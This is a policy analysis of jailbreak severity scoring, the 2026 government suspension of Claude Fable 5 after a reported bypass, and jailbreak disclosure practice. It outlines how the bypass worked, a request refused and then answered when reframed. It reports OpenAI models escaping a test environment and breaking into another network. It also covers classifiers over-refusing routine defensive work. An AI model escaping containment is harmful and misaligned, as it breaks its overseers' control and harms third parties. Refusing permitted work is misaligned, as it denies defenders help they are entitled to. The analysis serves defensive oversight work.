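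### Adding marks on an exponential scale

A scale whose levels are supposed to rise exponentially can use a sum of marks if the marks are logarithmic, as on the scales for earthquakes and loudness. Adding logarithmic marks multiplies the quantities they represent. If every mark, on any axis, stands for a threefold increase in seriousness, then a jailbreak that gains one mark on each of two axes is 3 × 3 = 9 times as serious.

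This reading also explains the rule about zero. If the capability gain is zero, the product is zero, however large the other factors are. Zero has no logarithm, so no number of marks can represent it, and the scale needs a separate instruction to stop.

It would be much harder to show that a mark is worth the same on every axis. Suppose, with invented figures, that each level is five times as serious as the one below and spans three marks. Each mark then multiplies the seriousness by about 1.7 (the cube root of 5). Three extra marks for capability gain could take a jailbreak from slightly helping a beginner to doing an expert's work with severe consequences, yet they would raise its seriousness only fivefold, the same as three extra marks for discoverability. A disabled hospital network is surely more than five times as serious as a defaced website, so marks for capability gain should probably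 count for more. Anthropic can correct the weights when it has enough real cases to compare. Until then, an assessor can use the power to raise a jailbreak's level.

At the bottom of the scale, a small disagreement between assessors can also change the rating sharply. In the invented example, the jailbreak had full marks on three axes but stayed at CJS-0 because free tools could do the same work. If an assessor decided that the free tools were slightly worse, the capability gain would be just above zero, all the other marks would count, and the rating could jump by several levels.

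Averaging or adding CJS levels is misleading. If each level is five times as serious as the last, one CJS-4 jailbreak is as serious as 25 at CJS-2, and a developer's average level of 2.1 for the year doesn't show whether it had an emergency.

### Severity and likelihood in one number

Risk analysts usually estimate severity and likelihood separately. CJS combines them. Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker obtains, while ease of weaponization and discoverability affect how many attackers obtain it and how soon. Two jailbreaks can reach the same level for opposite reasons. For example, one might give expert-level help but be known only to the researcher who reported it, while another might give modest help but be widely shared on social media. The developer should keep the first quiet and has time to repair it carefully. Secrecy is useless for the second, and a quick, rough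 fix may be best.

A developer with a queue of reports needs an order in which to handle them, and a combined rating provides one. Combining the four marks does little harm if the developer also reports them separately. A published CVSS score, for example, normally comes with a line of abbreviations that records each answer used to calculate it, so a reader who disagrees with one can recalculate the score.

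Discoverability is the hardest of the four factors to score. Anthropic gives it zero if a trusted reporter keeps the technique confidential, and full marks if the technique is so easy to find that it might as well be public. A one-line prompt that a trusted researcher has kept secret meets both descriptions. Scoring it zero would be a mistake, because other people could still come up with the same prompt. Even when a technique is hard to find, its score can go from zero to the maximum overnight if somebody leaks it. A cautious assessor could calculate the severity level twice, once as things stand and once as if the technique were public, and plan for the higher one.

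None of the four axes measures whether attackers are already using the jailbreak. When Anthropic first outlined the scale, its example of the most severe class was a jailbreak in active use to devastate power grids or banking systems. That jailbreak scores the same as an identical one that nobody has used. An assessor can again raise the level, but active use is such an obvious reason for urgency that the scale itself should include it. SSVC does, and distinguishes between no known exploitation, a working demonstration, and active exploitation.

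### What the technique can reach

A CJS rating applies to a jailbreak technique, so it doesn't account for what the model can access in a given product. Resilient Cyber objects to this omission.

Anthropic could reply that it doesn't know what every customer has connected to the model, and that a developer has to rate a jailbreak before thousands of customers have assessed their own systems. CVSS handles the same problem by providing a general score that each organisation can adjust with the environmental metrics. This division of labour is good in theory, but Resilient Cyber says that, in its experience, most organisations never adjust the published score, and it expects the same to happen with jailbreaks.

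A developer could make the omission less harmful by publishing two or three ratings for typical deployments, such as a chatbot without tools, an assistant that can read private files, and an agent that can run commands. Customers would use the rating for the deployment closest to their product. These ratings would be approximate, but a company that runs agents would find an approximate rating for an agent more useful than a precise one for a chatbot.

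### Harms other than hacking

CJS covers only cyber misuse, so it has no level for the bomb plans that the GAO's investigators obtained or for a jailbreak that unblocks dangerous medical advice. Anthropic also excludes fraud and scams that involve no malware from the scope of its cyber classifiers, so a jailbreak that helped someone run romance scams on thousands of people would presumably get no CJS rating either.

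One reason for starting with hacking is that assessors can measure the baseline. They can run a free scanner or a weaker model on the same program and see whether it finds the same flaw. Nobody can safely run a similar test of a jailbroken model's advice on a pathogen. The existing disputes were also about hacking, and a narrow scale that people agree on may be more useful than a disputed general one.

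Anthropic set up an open programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 after the US government had intervened over that subject, but it has no equivalent for chemical, biological and other weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* concludes that outside pressure, more than the severity of the risk, seems to determine which subjects get such a programme, and calls for a matching one for weapons.

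Extending CJS to other kinds of harm would require changing its criteria. Capability gain applies to biology fairly easily, but breadth does not. A jailbreak that helps with only one pathogen would score low on breadth, even though one successful attack could kill more people than many computer break-ins. For a user in distress, capability gain has no clear meaning, since the person at risk isn't trying to attack anyone. A separate scale for each kind of harm would probably work better, provided that "critical" meant roughly the same severity on each. Otherwise a developer with one team of engineers couldn't tell which report to deal with first.

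### Developers rating their own models

Resilient Cyber compares a jailbreak scale run by AI companies to a vulnerability scale run by the companies whose software has the flaws. A company that rates flaws in its own product has an interest in a low rating. Under CJS, that interest is strongest when the company scores capability gain, because a zero there is enough for the whole report to be dismissed, and the company can reach a zero by finding another tool that does the same thing.

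Some software vendors rate the flaws in their own products, and they are not always lenient. Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw in Copilot higher than the US National Vulnerability Database did, and the SearchLeak flaw lower. Developers also have the best evidence, because they can run the model without its safeguards, search their logs for the technique and test a fix the same day. An outside assessor without this access would often have to guess.

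Outsiders can still check part of a severity rating. FAR.AI's cost estimates, announced in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, are evidence about how easy jailbreaks are to find and use, and they cover chemical and biological misuse as well as hacking. They don't measure capability gain, the axis that depends most on the developer's judgement.

Anthropic's reporting programme gives outsiders another way to challenge a severity rating. According to AI Frontiers, anyone may submit a cyber jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish the findings once the timing is agreed with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. A researcher who disagrees with a rating can therefore share the findings so that someone else can repeat the comparison with weaker models. The programme doesn't pay, so it relies on volunteers.

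The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the companies have also begun to plan a self-regulatory body, modelled on the organisation that oversees brokers and investment firms in the United States. Such a body could stop a company from rating jailbreaks of its own models, but the companies being rated would still be its members. Resilient Cyber would prefer an organisation with a wider membership, such as OWASP or the Cloud Security Alliance.

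For software flaws, the public catalogue often lists the vendor's score beside an independent one, and readers can see from a large difference that the flaw should be reassessed. Jailbreaks could be scored the same way without a new institution. The developer would publish its four scores, and an assessor with confidential access to the technique and the model's output would publish another four. If the developer gave zero for capability gain and the assessor gave three, the public would know to ask how each had judged capability gain, even if neither could reveal the prompt.

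## From a severity rating to a decision: the suspension of Claude Fable 5

After a developer rates a jailbreak's severity, someone still has to decide whether to monitor it, block it, restrict access to the model or withdraw the model. In June 2026 the US government made that decision about Claude Fable 5 in roughly a day, before Anthropic had published its severity scale. All users lost access to the model for more than two weeks.

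### From release to suspension in four days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 9 June. A week earlier, an executive order had set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show new models to the government before release. A person close to Anthropic said the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its deployment, according to Reuters reporting carried in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

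On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without giving details of the threat.

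Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users that night.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick let a group of trusted US organisations use Mythos 5 again, while reserving the right to change the list "at any time". He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, but only to selected users. That order makes sense if the government cared mainly about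 who could reach the underlying model.

### What each side said the bypass showed

The letter said that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. It did not describe the bypass, and the other details came from unnamed officials. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* repeats the claim that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of the underlying model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the suspension would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything.

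In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a House committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He added that this kind of letter did not need review by other departments.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same evening as the letter, said the demonstration had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic tested this more carefully over the next two weeks and reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and at least eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the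 same.

Amazon has not discussed the report in public. The fullest outside account comes from Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first programme for paying researchers who report flaws and who received the paper privately from Anthropic. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she concludes that what the researchers did "is not a guardrail bypass." She writes that they used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review but answered a request that she considers ordinary defensive work. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the answer into scripts for testing the repairs.

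Moussouris is not neutral, since Anthropic chose her and she spent years negotiating exemptions from export controls for security work. But she sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, and her description is specific enough for Amazon or the government to contradict if it were wrong. However, it conflicts with press reports, summarised in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), that the bypass gave access to abilities such as finding previously unknown flaws.

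She also goes further than Anthropic, which calls the technique a minor bypass. Fable 5 refused one request and then gave much of the same information in reply to another. The safeguards therefore failed to block something they were supposed to block, and the important question is whether that failure mattered.

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models answers only part of that question. Known and planted flaws may be easy to find, and a test that every model passes can't show how much better the best one is. The government was worried about what else Fable 5 might do. An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because none of them passed the bar that Mythos had set. To settle this, someone would have to try the same technique on software whose flaws only the strongest model can find. Anthropic states that the technique exposed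 no such ability, but the retest it describes covers only the tasks in Amazon's report. The officials gave no public example of a serious flaw found this way.

The government's motives were also in dispute. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put the company on a national security blacklist. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner asked whether objective security concerns or "something else" had motivated the controls. A bad motive wouldn't make the technical concern wrong, but the possibility of one is a reason to want the evidence in writing.

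### The safety margin and the price of the fix

Anthropic's classifiers handle requests that range from plainly harmless to plainly harmful, with a large ambiguous group in between, such as requests to look for security flaws. The company blocks the harmful and ambiguous requests, as well as a band of probably harmless ones that it calls the safety margin.

The margin catches some harmful requests that the classifiers mistake for milder ones. It also means that a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the line probably reaches something harmless. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger margin than any of its earlier models, and at the end of June it said that every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 had got no further than the margin or, at worst, the ambiguous requests.

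When a developer blocks more harmless requests to leave a wider margin, there are more ways to bypass its safeguards without obtaining anything dangerous. The same help was available from other models without a bypass, so their developers had no jailbreak to explain. A regulator that reacts to any bypass, even a harmless one, would punish the developer with the wider margin.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure is only weak evidence of how well the classifier would block other techniques. Anthropic concedes in its announcement that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more.

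Even a small increase in the share of harmless requests refused can affect a lot of people. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model receives 100,000 coding requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. The old classifier blocks 95 of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. A stricter classifier blocks 99 of the harmful requests and 3% of the harmless ones. It stops four more harmful requests a day and refuses 1,998 more harmless ones, or about 500 for each additional harmful request stopped. That could be justified if the four requests came from people attacking a power grid, but not if those people could get the same answer elsewhere.

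When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws in Anthropic's retest. Someone who repeats the Amazon experiment may therefore still get much the same result from an Anthropic model, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervene. Blocking the request does more good when someone tries the technique on harder targets, where Fable 5 would be better than Opus 4.8.

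The same arrangement eases the burden on honest users, who get a weaker model's answer instead of none. Moussouris thinks the burden is still too great. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she points out that routine coding and debugging are defenders' daily work, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5. She expects other American developers to adopt oversensitive safeguards too, to avoid being singled out.

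In at least one case, refusals hindered the investigation of a cyberattack. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's network. Five senators wrote in a letter, which Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) published in August, that the victim had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models kept refusing to help. The senators didn't say which American models refused, so this is evidence about strict safeguards in general, not about the new classifier.

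### Questions that lead to an action

Some security teams decide what to do about a flaw without first scoring its severity. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), CISA's decision tree for software flaws, consists of a few questions with a fixed set of answers, and each combination of answers leads to an action. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute created it with CISA in 2019, according to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*. "Stakeholder-specific" means that the company that writes a fix, the organisation that installs it and the body that coordinates them each have their own tree, because they face different decisions about the same flaw.

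The guide that CISA (2022) published for its own tree asks four things:

- Exploitation: is there no sign of it, a public demonstration, or reliable evidence that attackers are using the flaw?
- Automation: can an attacker reliably automate the attack, from finding targets to breaking in?
- Technical impact: does the attacker gain partial or total control of the software?
- Mission and well-being: is the possible effect on essential services and on people low, medium or high?

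Each of the 36 possible combinations of answers leads to one of four decisions. "Track" means repairing the flaw on the normal schedule, and "Track*" means the same with closer watching. "Attend" means involving supervisors and repairing the flaw sooner than usual. "Act" means involving the leadership and repairing the flaw as soon as possible. An assessor who doesn't know an answer can't put "unknown" and has to choose the most reasonable assumption.

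On 10 June 2026, the day after Fable 5's release, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to set their repair deadlines in a similar way. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out the rules, which use four yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw is on CISA's list of exploited flaws, whether outsiders can reach the affected system over a public network, whether an attack can run automatically, and whether it gives total control. The answers determine the deadline, which ranges from three days, with a check for intruders, to the next major upgrade.

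### The Fable 5 report in CISA's tree

CISA designed its tree for software flaws, so some of its terms need to be reinterpreted for a jailbreak. Here "automation" means that an attacker can use the technique repeatedly without skilled work, and "total" impact means that the technique gives access to everything the safeguards were protecting. The table assumes a high effect on services and people throughout, because a model that finds serious flaws could help someone attack a hospital.

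| Reading of the report | Exploitation | Automation | Impact | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moussouris's account, with the technique still confidential | None | No | Partial | Track |
| The same, once the technique is public | Public demonstration | No | Partial | Track* |
| The officials' account, assuming that attackers could automate it | None | Yes | Total | Attend |
| The same, with evidence that attackers are using it | Active | Yes | Total | Act |

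The second row soon applied to Moussouris's account, because her own article described the technique. "Act" appears only in the last row, and in CISA's full table no combination leads to it without active exploitation. Even if the officials were right about everything, the tree would have led to a faster repair and not a withdrawal, since even its most urgent decision is a repair.

Applying the deadlines for federal agencies gives a similar result. A jailbreak is very unlikely to be on a list of exploited software flaws, but anyone could reach Fable 5 over the internet. The deadline would therefore be 60 days on Moussouris's account and three days on the officials' account. Anthropic announced its new classifier 18 days after the letter, well within the first deadline but much too late for the second. According to the Anthropic source, the government's deadline was 90 minutes.

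Officials could fairly object that the tree relies on what has already happened. CISA's guide states that the question about exploitation does not predict future attacks, and a model that has been public for three days has almost no history. It is also hard for anyone but the developer to see whether a jailbreak is being used, so a lack of public evidence means less than it would for a software flaw. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* suggests a top category for software suppliers, "Immediate", that can include pausing normal operations, so a temporary withdrawal is compatible with this approach.

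For a jailbreak, searching the developer's logs would answer the first question better than public reports do. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, so in June it could have searched everything since the release. Neither of its public accounts of the episode gives the result of such a search. Its later report on misuse, which covered the period up to August, found no malicious hacking on Fable 5, which supports answering "none" in hindsight.

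The tree also leaves out the harm each response would do. That matters a great deal here because the suspension took both models away from defenders as well as attackers, and more than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift it. Restricting access by nationality was also poorly suited to the problem. If Anthropic had been able to identify its users' nationalities, any American who knew the technique could still have used it. Blocking the technique or temporarily limiting security-related requests would have addressed the bypass more directly, but officials would have had to rely on a company they said they no longer trusted.

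The legal basis was unusual too. The law firm Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and had advised in the past that remote access to software is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive set aside.

On Anthropic's scale, the company's finding about weaker models would mean no capability gain and therefore the lowest rating. This isn't independent support for Anthropic's position, because the company drafted the scale in response to the suspension. If both sides had agreed on a scale beforehand, they would at least have known what to argue about. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked for that kind of information in a letter that Representative Liccardo's office (2026) published. They asked whether the worrying capability was unique to one model, whether the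 department had tested other models against the same standard, and what would get the controls lifted.

When Lutnick lifted the export restrictions, he cited his department's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The wording suggests that the new safeguards had changed the assessment, but it includes no threshold that another developer could aim for. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler described the controls as a step towards objective standards for the whole government. In August the five senators were still asking how the administration would tell an isolated jailbreak from a fixable weakness or an unacceptable capability.

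### How developers receive jailbreak reports

Anthropic had to work out what the government was worried about. It said on 12 June that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the directive. In software security, someone who finds a flaw traditionally tells the maker and waits a few months for a fix before publishing.

Jailbreak reporting falls far short of that, according to an August 2026 article in AI Frontiers by Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both companies run paid bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To take part, researchers have to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's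 terms forbid participants to disclose even jailbreaks it has fixed, unless it consents. OpenAI's terms cover all prompts, findings and communications. It isn't clear that participants may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. For jailbreaks related to hacking, Anthropic has the open but unpaid programme it announced as the suspension ended.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. Google argues that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, and relies on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found no acknowledgement, no way to follow up, and nowhere to describe a method rather than a single bad answer. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance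 on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

They suspect that fear of lawsuits is partly to blame, since a written record of a known danger could help a plaintiff prove negligence. This is plausible but harder to check than the terms they quote, and they don't show that any company ignored a report for this reason. Both also have a personal stake, because Barton-Cooper is one of the researchers whose reports went unanswered and FAR.AI tests models for developers.

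Some secrecy is justified, because publishing a jailbreak before the developer fixes it will help attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential. They would let researchers tell governments and other affected developers immediately, and describe their work publicly in general terms after the jailbreak is fixed or a set period has passed. They also want year-round programmes covering every serious kind of harm, published grading criteria, appeals to an independent expert, and regular sharing of jailbreak data between companies.

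For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them by one standard, alert every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, and publish how long each repair took. CERT/CC has done similar work for software since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that feeds reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process, but it depends on developers choosing to take part.

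If a clearinghouse had existed in June, an independent assessor might have compared Fable 5 with weaker models before the suspension rather than after it. But the government acted within about a day, so the assessor would have needed access to the models and a team ready to start that night. Anthropic has since promised to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock, and has told the government that it will quickly pass on "significant" jailbreaks, though the company decides which ones are significant.

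### What the law requires developers to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the incidents the law lists involve actual harm, such as injuries after somebody steals a model's parameters. The exception is when a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. This covers the model's behaviour, not a user's trick, so a jailbreak that has harmed nobody generally doesn't count.

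The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, also requires incident reports mainly for serious harm, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. But developers must also update their risk report to the EU's AI Office if they have reason to believe that their grounds for accepting a model's risks no longer hold. Anthropic had no such reason if its account of the Amazon report is right. If the officials are right that the technique gave access to the model's full hacking abilities, a developer bound by the code would probably have had to send an update, even though nobody had yet used the technique to do harm.
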